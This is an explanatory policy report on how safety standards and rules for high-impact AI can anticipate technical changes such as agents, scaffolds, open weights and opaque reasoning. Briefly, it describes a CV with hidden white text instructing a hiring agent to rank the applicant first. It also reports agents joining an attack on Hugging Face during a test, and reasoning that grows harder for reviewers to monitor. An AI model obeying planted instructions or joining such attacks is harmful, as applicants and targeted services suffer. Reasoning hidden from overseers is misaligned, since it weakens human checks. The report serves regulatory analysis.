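# Anticipating technical change when setting safety and security standards for high-impact AI systems

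## High-impact AI systems and how standards for them are made

High-impact AI systems are those whose errors or misuse can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, or the critical services they rely on. Examples include software that reads medical scans, steers vehicles, balances a power grid or decides who gets a loan. Governments write rules for these systems, and standards bodies write the technical documents that developers follow to meet those rules. Both the rules and the standards reflect what their drafters knew about the technology at the time, but drafters can try to allow in advance for later changes.

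Suppose a vendor sells a hiring tool built on a scoring model, a program that takes in a CV and returns a number. A recruiter uses the number to decide whom to call. An auditor tests the scores for accuracy, compares the results for men and women, and certifies the product. Two years later, the vendor rebuilds it on an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human direction. The agent reads an applicant's CV, looks her up online, writes to her with questions, and sends either an invitation or a rejection. The product does the same job for the same customers and keeps its certificate, but the auditor tested only the original model's scores, not which websites the agent searches or which questions it sends.

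The example is hypothetical, but people who write standards know the problem well. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about fairness in large language models, the text-generating systems on which most current agents run. They found that standards bodies had developed many existing standards with classifiers in mind, which sort data into groups. An auditor can check a hiring classifier by counting who got a job interview, but has much less to count when a system generates text. Interviewees also noted that developers change language models constantly, so a certificate might lose its value soon after it is issued.

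### Standards, regulations and codes of practice

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document, approved by consensus by a recognised body, that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Both work through national standards bodies, with one vote per country. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating and 25 observing members in the two organisations' joint subcommittee on AI. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes its own voluntary guidance. It also collects outside comments on early drafts, which it then passes to the standards committees.

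Regulations are legally binding rules written by legislators or by agencies to which they have granted that power. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Many of its duties are general. For instance, it requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, supply the detail in harmonised standards, which they write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start from the assumption that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard remains voluntary, but few companies will want to prove compliance another way, because doing so is harder.

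A code of practice is a looser instrument than a standard. The European AI Office, the European Commission's department for the AI Act, organised the drafting of one for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, and signatories can show compliance with the Act by adhering to the code. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

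### Sorting systems by what people use them for

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines the term "high-impact AI". According to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the term covers systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed field. The fields are energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, judgments about individuals such as employment and loan assessments, transport, public-service decisions, and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add fields by presidential decree. *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, from the employment law firm Littler, suggests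 that CV screening and candidate ranking may fall under the definition.

Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a law firm commentary, describes a two-step test for deciding whether a system is high-impact, taken from the Ministry of Science and ICT's draft guidelines. An operator first asks whether the system works in a listed field, and then whether its impact is significant, given its purpose, functions and context of use. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025) says the draft decree directed the minister to weigh the area of use; the extent, severity and frequency of risks to fundamental rights; and the particular features of the field. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry then announced it would finalise the decree largely as drafted.

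The second step depends heavily on human review. *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen) analyses the 2026 guidelines, under which a system generally falls outside the category if a person with proper authority examines its output in substance and makes the final decision. Perfunctory approval is not enough. For decisions about individuals, the guidelines also consider how much the decision changes someone's rights and whether the person can recover from the harm. In some sectors human review plays no part. For example, whether a medical device falls within the category depends on its class under a separate Korean statute.

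While a recruiter reads the hiring tool's scores and makes the decision, the vendor can fairly argue that the product is not high-impact. Once the agent sends rejections by itself, that argument no longer holds, even though the use is the same. Eichen also reports that a company becomes a developer under the law, with a developer's duties, when it builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. The Korean test can therefore respond to a technical change, provided that somebody applies it again. Both Eichen and Shin & Kim (2026), a Seoul law firm, describe the assessment as something a company does before it offers the product, and neither describes a fixed date for repeating it.

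Korean critics think the category is too vague to be a useful guide. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, argues that the decree leaves the definition unclear and that the ministry should clarify it for each use with sector regulators. Financial News (2026) quotes Choi Kyoungjin, president of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association, who considers unclear regulation worse than strict regulation and gives this definition as the main example. The newspaper also reports a complaint that the drafters did not anticipate physical AI (AI in robots and other machines). Legislators are already considering a bill, dated 21 July 2026, that would extend the definition for systems that affect workers (Digital Policy Alert, *Bill amending AI Basic Act to expand definition of high-impact AI*, 2026).

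The United States has no equivalent federal statute, but the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the memorandum merged two earlier categories, one for systems that affect rights and one for systems that affect safety. AI is now high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to employment or credit, health, critical infrastructure or sensitive government assets. The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including pre-employment screening for federal jobs. An official who thinks a listed system does not qualify must explain why in writing.

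OMB treats human review differently from the Korean ministry. A system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a recruiter's signature does not take the tool out of the category. To do that, the vendor or agency would have to show that the score is not a principal basis for the decision. The memorandum also requires agencies to plan a reassessment after any "significant modification", which means an update to the system or its context that meaningfully alters its impact, so that earlier evaluations, training or documentation would now mislead people. Replacing the scoring model with the agent would almost certainly qualify. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so a private employer would not have to comply.

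The EU AI Act uses the term "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an independent check under EU product law, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Its employment entry includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A provider may claim an exemption for a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but the exemption never covers systems that profile people, as tools that score candidates usually do. The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk duties, which include risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.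 Providers of hiring tools assess their own conformity, and outside certification is optional.

All three regimes classify systems mainly by use. This gives them some resistance to technical change, because a hiring tool stays in the same category whatever technique it uses. OMB even instructs agencies that no system is too simple to count as AI. The tests and documents are more vulnerable to technical change, because people write them for the techniques in use at the time.

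### Sorting models by what they can do

Other rules apply to models regardless of their use and rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the usual kind of language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute is a total, not a speed, but commentators sometimes confuse the two. Lee, for example, gives the Korean threshold in operations per second.

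Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when it answers or acts. It comes to roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If the model above reads a CV of 1,000 tokens and returns a score, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If it works as an agent and processes 200,000 tokens of web pages, messages and intermediate reasoning, it uses 200 times as much inference compute on the same applicant, although its training compute is the same in both cases.

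The AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models and presumes above a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. (This term is unrelated to "high-impact AI" in the Korean or American sense.) Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

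South Korea has a track of this kind alongside its list of uses. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American exporters to distinguish between the two. Whether a system counts as large-scale advanced AI depends on its training compute, use of state-of-the-art technology and potential for broad impact, and systems that qualify carry separate duties. One product can fall under both tracks.

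Suppose the hiring agent runs on a model that another company trained. That company is responsible for the model under Article 55 or SB 53, whatever its customers use it for. The vendor is responsible for the hiring tool under the high-risk list, whether the tool contains a small scoring model or an agent. Rebuilding the tool as an agent changes neither its purpose nor the training compute of the underlying model, so both sorting rules can miss the change. A rule on modifications like OMB's, or a fresh look at human review as in Korea, is more likely to catch it.

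### Safety and security

The European code covers safety and security in one chapter, and the two words are often used together. Safety is about accidental harm. If the hiring agent confuses two people with the same name and rejects the wrong one, that is a safety failure in a broad sense, since nobody intended it. Security means protection against attack and theft, such as an applicant hiding a line of white text in her CV that instructs the agent to rank her first, or an intruder copying the model's parameters.

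The distinction between safety and security affects how far ahead anyone can predict risks. An engineer can estimate an accident rate from past operation and expect it to hold while conditions stay similar, but attackers look for whatever the last test left out. OMB includes deliberate manipulation of a system among its risk factors, but leaves the security of training data to other rules. Standards bodies have also tended to write separate documents, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI.

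### From proposal to published standard

An ISO/IEC standard passes through a fixed series of stages. None of them requires the committee to consider how the technology may change, but most allow it to.

| Stage | What happens | Where a forecast could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or committee proposes a project and its scope; members vote, and some commit experts | The proposer could list technical changes likely during the standard's life |
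| Preparatory | A working group writes a first draft | Experts could choose tests and margins with those changes in mind |
| Committee | National members comment and look for consensus | Members could dispute the forecast and add evidence |
| Enquiry | All national bodies comment and vote on a full draft over twelve weeks | Members could update the forecast while the substance is still open |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text; the committee may skip this vote if it made no technical changes after the enquiry | Practically nowhere, since only editorial corrections remain |
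| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard and later review it | The committee could name a date or event that reopens the text |

ISO projects run for 18, 24 or 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi. If a project takes 36 months and the standard is first reviewed five years after publication, a forecast of technical change made at the proposal stage has to cover eight years. A forecast made at the enquiry stage is more up to date, but by then members have spent years agreeing on the text and will be reluctant to reopen it. The proposal stage therefore seems better for broad questions, such as whether the scope should use the term "scoring model" at all, and the enquiry stage for numbers. In Europe, there is an even earlier opportunity when the Commission decides what to ask CEN and CENELEC to draft.

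It also matters who takes part in writing the standards. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI as largely absent from the formal standards bodies, while some established technology companies placed experts on several national committees at once. The people who know most about the next generation of models may therefore take no part, and some of those who do have a commercial interest in what the committee expects. Wider participation would help but would also slow the work, since new members have joined late and reopened points on which the others had nearly agreed.

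ISO and IEC have quicker routes. An outside organisation can write a specification and submit it for approval, and some documents can go through a fast-track procedure. Roberts and Ziosi consider both routes still slow compared with AI development, and they warn that less scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own preferences adopted. Any forecast in such a document would be the submitting organisation's own, and others would have less time to test it.

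## How a technical change raises the stakes of a system already in use

A committee that wants to allow for technical change first has to decide which changes matter. Vendors update their software constantly, and most updates leave the risk about the same. The changes that matter most for a rule already in force are magnifying changes, which come after lawmakers or standards bodies have regulated a category of system and increase the harm it can do. Rebuilding the hiring tool as an agent is a magnifying change because the tool could always wrongly reject an applicant, but now no recruiter checks the decision before the rejection letter goes out.

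New hazards, performance drift and wider use can look similar to a magnifying change. A new hazard is a kind of harm the drafters did not consider, usually because earlier systems could not cause it. If the agent finds an applicant's medical history online and repeats it in an email to her referee, a limit on scoring errors would not prevent this, and the drafters need a new requirement. After a magnifying change, the existing requirement addresses the right harm but is too weak. Performance drift can happen without a technical change, because the tool becomes less accurate as job titles, CVs and applicants change around it. Wider use can also happen without one. When another employer buys the same product, its mistakes harm more people, but a regulator can track that through sales figures without knowing anything about the technology.

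These categories overlap in practice. A web browser lets an agent cause existing harms more often and also cause new ones. A technical change that makes a model cheaper leads to wider use.

### Counting the errors nobody catches

A simple formula shows how better technology can do more harm:

uncaught errors = decisions × error rate × share not caught

In a hypothetical case, a government office uses a tool to decide benefit claims, and staff review the results. The office then replaces the tool with an agent that is more accurate and handles more claims.

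| | Old tool | New agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 100,000 | 500,000 | × 5 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.5% | × 0.5 |
| Errors made | 1,000 | 2,500 | × 2.5 |
| Share staff do not catch | 10% | 80% | × 8 |
| Uncaught errors | 100 | 2,000 | × 20 |

The harm grew twentyfold even though the error rate halved. Both systems would meet a standard that allowed at most 1% errors, and the agent would appear safer by that measure.

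Most of the increase comes from the drop in the share of errors that staff catch, from 90% to 20%. A drop that large is plausible if the office hires nobody new. The same staff can still read 100,000 files a year as carefully as before, but that is now a fifth of the total, so they catch about 18% of the errors. To bring uncaught errors back down to 100, they would have to catch 96%. If they still caught only 20%, the agent's error rate would have to fall to 0.025%, one fortieth of the old tool's.

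The formula treats all errors as equally bad and independent of each other, and some of the changes below break one or both assumptions. It also covers only accidents. For misuse, a rough equivalent is attempts × success rate × share not blocked. A more capable system raises the middle term here instead of lowering it, so the same improvement can make a system safer against accidents but more dangerous when used for fraud.

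### Post-training enhancements

A post-training enhancement is an improvement to a trained model that costs far less than training the model again. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorted the enhancements of the time into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, methods of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on selected examples). A scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the program around a model that organises its steps and connects it to tools and memory.

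Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a reading test are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues converted every gain into training compute. They noted the score of a model trained with compute C and using an enhancement, then estimated the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

One case in the survey concerns mathematical word problems. A model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it picked the solution it rated most likely to be correct. With this checker, a model of 6 billion parameters outscored a model of 175 billion that had no checker. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the checker helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning the checker took about 0.05% of the compute used for the original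 training. Most of the enhancements in the survey were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5-fold, and some to increasing it more than 20-fold, while fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

These results come mainly from 2022 and 2023. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. Their extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million for one maths test, and they acknowledged that some of its estimates looked implausibly high. The gains are also narrower than those from extra training, which tends to help with most tasks. A calculator, for example, helps with sums. Even so, a gain of 5 matters to a rule based on training compute. With that gain, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform on the relevant task like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, twice the EU's threshold, but its recorded training compute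 would hardly change.

How fast such gains accumulate is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements triple efficiency every year. At that rate, efficiency would increase about 240-fold over the five years before a first review. The estimate is rough, though, and the published record of enhancements is short.

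Newer experiments measure part of the effect directly by keeping the model fixed and changing only the scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 percentage points apart, or 14 if runs interrupted by a software fault count as failures. For GPT-5.5 the gap was 6 points. Stronger models did not reliably depend less on the scaffold, contrary to Starace's prediction before the experiment, and the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder tasks. However, the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, so the gap between scaffolds does not isolate the effect of how the steps are organised.

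*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) also reports that Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points on a set of software-repair tasks when run with its developer's scaffold instead of a public one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote a scaffold for itself and gained 17 to 22 points of accuracy. It gained even more with scaffolds that stronger models wrote for it. A vendor could therefore improve an old product by having each new model write a scaffold for it, without replacing the product's original model.

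Small tests exaggerate these effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks, but another model's score moved by 13 points when the test was repeated with nothing changed. There is also serious evidence that elaborate scaffolds add little. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) had models compete on machine-learning engineering tasks with equal time and hardware. By far the largest improvement came from an environment in which the model could read files, run its own code and correct what failed. Adding search procedures or teams of agents brought no significant further gain. An elaborate harness came out ahead only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and that lead was within the margin of error.

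These findings are compatible if the main change is the move from producing text to acting with tools. A regulator who can watch for only one kind of modification should probably watch for that one. But a system does not necessarily become less safe by as many points as it becomes more capable. Starace cites Gringras's large controlled study of six frontier models, in which the scaffold had little effect on safety scores when the test format stayed the same.

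### More computation for each answer

A deployer can also improve a system by letting it compute for longer. The model can reason at greater length before it answers, or write many answers and submit the best. Davidson and colleagues found that a version of AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, with 300 million parameters and a million candidate programs per problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. Making a thousand times as many attempts therefore improved results more than using about 100 times as much training compute, and the user could decide for each problem whether to make the extra attempts.

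The trade has limits, because a person or program must recognise the best answer. When Brilliantov and colleagues let an agent make independent attempts and submit the one it judged best, the submission scored almost 7 percentile points below the agent's best attempt. Software tests often show which program works, but no such test exists for a benefits decision that depends on whether a couple live together.

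Higher spending on computing does not always indicate greater capability either, so a rule that uses cost to identify a model's most capable configuration can pick the wrong one. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of reasoning, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a series of unfamiliar puzzle games at several settings of reasoning effort. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the foundation's standard harness, the model scored 17.5% at low effort for about $38,000 and 62.7% at maximum effort for about $26,000. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% and cost more than at either of those settings.

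### Tools, memory and autonomy

Tools let an AI system act on its errors. The old benefits tool could only recommend that staff stop a payment, whereas an agent with access to the payment system can stop it. Memory lets the agent carry facts, and any mistakes in them, from one step to the next. Autonomy removes the points at which a person would have checked the work. Of the changes in this section, these affect the most terms of the formula at once: the number of decisions, the share of errors not caught, and the harm each error does.

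Memory's effect on capability is now well documented. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test on the same kind of games with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect. With a harness that preserved reasoning and summarised old material, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at its best setting. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after publication,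 but gives the same two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Both features are ordinary settings that a customer can switch on, so a certification auditor who tests a product with one setting may learn little about how it runs with another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's test by accepting general settings available to every customer, provided that testers state the settings and the cost, but rejecting harnesses built for the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model on several scaffolds to judge the model itself, and treating the scaffold as part of the system to judge the deployed product. For a benefits or hiring tool, testing the deployed product is clearly the right choice.

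Listing an agent's tools in advance is hard when the agent can write its own. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and the model made its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find paths, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. It did not try to leave its confined environment, but an auditor who had approved "a code interpreter" would have approved all of those programs without seeing any of them. An agent can also perform better with fewer tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* includes a case in which cutting an agent's tools from fifteen to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

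There is less evidence on human review. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a risk-management profile for AI agents in February 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, the profile recommends mandatory human review for high-risk or unusual actions and warns that stored information can leak. It also warns that agents work at a volume and speed beyond what people can review directly, and may come to know more about a task than the people overseeing them. These are good reasons to expect the catch rate to fall, but they do not show by how much, and the profile describes many methods of measuring such risks as underdeveloped. The 20% in the benefits example is invented because there is no accepted real figure.

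Autonomy can also improve some outcomes. Starace found that structured scaffolds recovered from mistakes partway through a harder task more often than the simple scaffold did, and an agent that corrects itself leaves fewer errors for staff to find. In the formula, the error rate falls while the share of errors not caught rises, and a test that measures only accuracy will detect only the first change.

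### Falling prices and open weights

The price of an AI capability affects how many decisions an organisation hands over to a machine and how many people can attempt misuse. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how this price falls. Hardware prices determine how much compute an investment buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms determines how much performance that compute gives. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can keep their lead even as older capabilities spread (the performance effect).

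The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall quickly. Training a program to classify ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. An office that buys a finished model cares more about the cost of running it, which can also fall quickly. When ARC Prize changed Astra's harness at the same effort setting, the cost fell from about $26,000 to $17,000 and the score rose from 62.7% to 98.6%.

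Pilz and colleagues are fairly hopeful about severe misuse. Dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in models from the companies that invest the most, so governments can require those few companies to test for them and share what they find. There is then some time, though it is uncertain how much, to prepare defences before others can train such models. The argument depends on the leading companies noticing the capabilities and on defence being possible, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that defence is possible in some fields, such as biotechnology.

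Their point about ceilings is more relevant to everyday high-impact uses. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters and smaller developers catch up. Simple benefit claims may have a similar ceiling. Once several products decide these claims about as well as the rules permit, a stronger model improves decisions little, and the main change is that more offices can afford such a product. The number of automated decisions then grows even though the technology looks mature.

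Open weights shorten the interval that Pilz and colleagues hope to use. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot withdraw them. A developer that offers the model only through an online service can still block a customer or add a filter. Altering a model is cheap compared with training one. Davidson and colleagues put the cost of computing for GPT-4 at around $50 million and the cheapest fine-tuning at under 0.01% of the cost of training, or less than $5,000 at that scale. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's weights, but the same proportion would apply to an open model of similar size. More recently, Brilliantov and colleagues ran the models they tested on their own servers and found that two of the strongest, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, performed much better once they could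 work in a coding environment. Anyone who holds the weights can make that change without the developer knowing.

### One model under many systems

Most organisations that deploy AI do not train their own models, and many build on the same few. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) warned that a general-purpose model shared in this way could fail in several high-stakes fields at once. Unusual wording that confuses the model could affect a benefits office, a hospital and a bank on the same day. A later guide for developers, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), includes correlated bias and correlated failures among the factors that can make harm severe or catastrophic.

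The average number of failures does not reflect this risk. In another invented case, ten benefits offices each face a 5% chance per year of a serious fault. If they use ten unrelated tools, the chance that at least one office fails in a given year is about 40%, and the chance that all ten fail is negligible. If all ten run on one model and the fault lies in the model, the chance of any failure drops to 5%, but a failure affects every office. The expected number of office failures is 0.5 per year in both cases. But when all ten offices fail together, there may be no working office left to take over urgent claims, as a neighbouring office usually can when the tools are separate.

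The scaffold experiments suggest that the correlation is imperfect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that a different scaffold can change which tasks a system solves even when its overall score hardly moves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, scaffolds from different builders repaired partly different errors in the same model. Ten offices using the same model with different scaffolds would therefore share only some failures. A fault deep in the model, an attack designed for it, or a bad update from the developer could still affect all ten.

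### Agents that interact

When one agent acts on another's output, it can pass on the other's mistakes. Suppose the benefits office splits its agent into five, one each to read the form, check identity, look up income, apply the rules and write the letter. If each has a 0.5% chance of introducing an error that the others do not correct, about 2.5% of claims go wrong, compared with 1% under the old tool. An auditor who tested each agent separately would find only the 0.5% error rates and could miss this increase.

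According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile also warns that a malicious instruction can spread between agents like a computer worm, and that an agent that looks safe on its own can contribute to harm in a group. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. The incident made large-scale coordination between agents harder to dismiss as speculation.

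A group of agents can be less capable than a single agent. When Brilliantov and colleagues ran three agents in parallel and let them message each other, the agents earned a competition medal on 33% of tasks, compared with 56% for a single agent. They call the problem of coordinating strong agents an open question. A regulator therefore cannot easily predict from one agent's behaviour whether several agents together will pose more risk or less.

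### Reasoning that people cannot read

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A reviewer who reads the steps may find an error that isn't visible in the answer, such as a benefits agent mistaking a claimant's gross income for her net income. If a new design hides or shortens those steps, the reviewer has to redo the calculation, which someone with thousands of files to review will often not do. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

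ARC Prize's tests of Astra show two ways in which reasoning can become less accessible. The harness that produced near-perfect scores preserves a reasoning state that the testers cannot see. On the standard harness, the model's notes were visible but written in its own compact notation, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". ARC Prize admired the notes for their precision, and a patient reader could learn the notation, but a caseworker with a few minutes per file could not. Some of the features that improve performance here also hinder review, so developers have a commercial reason to adopt them before anyone has found a substitute for reading the steps.

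### What each kind of category would miss

A rule that covers a category of AI systems can fail in two ways when a technical change raises the stakes of a system already in use. The system may fall outside the category, or it may remain in the category without the rule requiring a new assessment. Categories defined by use mostly have the second problem, and categories defined by a model's training compute have both.

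| Change | What it mainly affects | Category by use | Category by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training enhancement | Error rate; success of misuse | Misses it unless the rule covers modifications | Misses it, since training compute barely rises |
| More inference compute | Error rate; success of misuse | Misses it | Misses it, since the threshold counts training only |
| Tools, memory, autonomy | Decisions; share not caught; harm per error | Catches part of it if the test asks about human review | Misses most of it, since deployers add these later |
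| Lower price, open weights | Number of decisions and attempts | Catches new users in listed fields, misses misuse elsewhere | Misses cheaper models that reach the old capability below the threshold |
| Shared model | How many systems fail together | Misses it, since it looks at one system at a time | Can catch it, since one developer is responsible for the model |
| Interacting agents | Error rate; spread of harm | Misses it if each agent has its own assessment | Misses it unless developers test agents in groups |
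| Unreadable reasoning | Share not caught | Catches it only if reviewers report the problem | Can catch it through duties to evaluate the model |

Both could miss the benefits agent, as they could the rebuilt hiring tool. If the office builds the agent on a small open model trained with well below 10²⁵ FLOP and writes the scaffold itself, the model category does not apply, and the listed use has not changed.

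The office could notice the change itself, but it would need more than the two figures it already has, which are the number of claims the agent decides and the number of decisions staff correct. Corrections count only the errors that staff caught. In the example, they fell from 900 a year to 500, which looks like progress. To estimate how many errors staff missed, somebody has to take a random sample of all the decisions, including those nobody reviewed, and decide those claims again from the beginning.

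## What measured trends can and cannot predict

The benefits office can estimate how often its agent fails today by checking a random sample of decisions. A committee starting to draft a standard for such agents needs to know what they will be able to do in three years, when the standard comes into force. The most common way to estimate this is extrapolation, which means choosing a measure of capability, working out how fast it has grown, and assuming that it will keep growing at that rate. If the measure doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) over T days. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the measure and the growth rate.

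### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposes rating a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in those fields to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it often uses an expert's estimate. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

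p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and h and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β makes the chance of success fall faster as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, close to what METR (2026) found for Claude Opus 4.6 in a March analysis of its own method. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortens the time horizon by about 90%.

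The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though commentators often mistake it for how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish these tasks much faster than people. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

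High-impact systems usually need much higher reliability than either horizon reflects. The benefits agent in the earlier example got 99.5% of claims right. One of the measure's main developers, writing for METR (2026) in January, estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with almost no faulty ones. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

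Most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, have a short useful life because they saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and the scores no longer separate them. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* illustrates how this limits forecasting. Someone who studied speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the scores for 2015, but not that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

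Epoch AI, a research organisation, deals with saturation by combining dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). Epoch fits these values to all the known scores at once, so it doesn't need data on how long tasks take people. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

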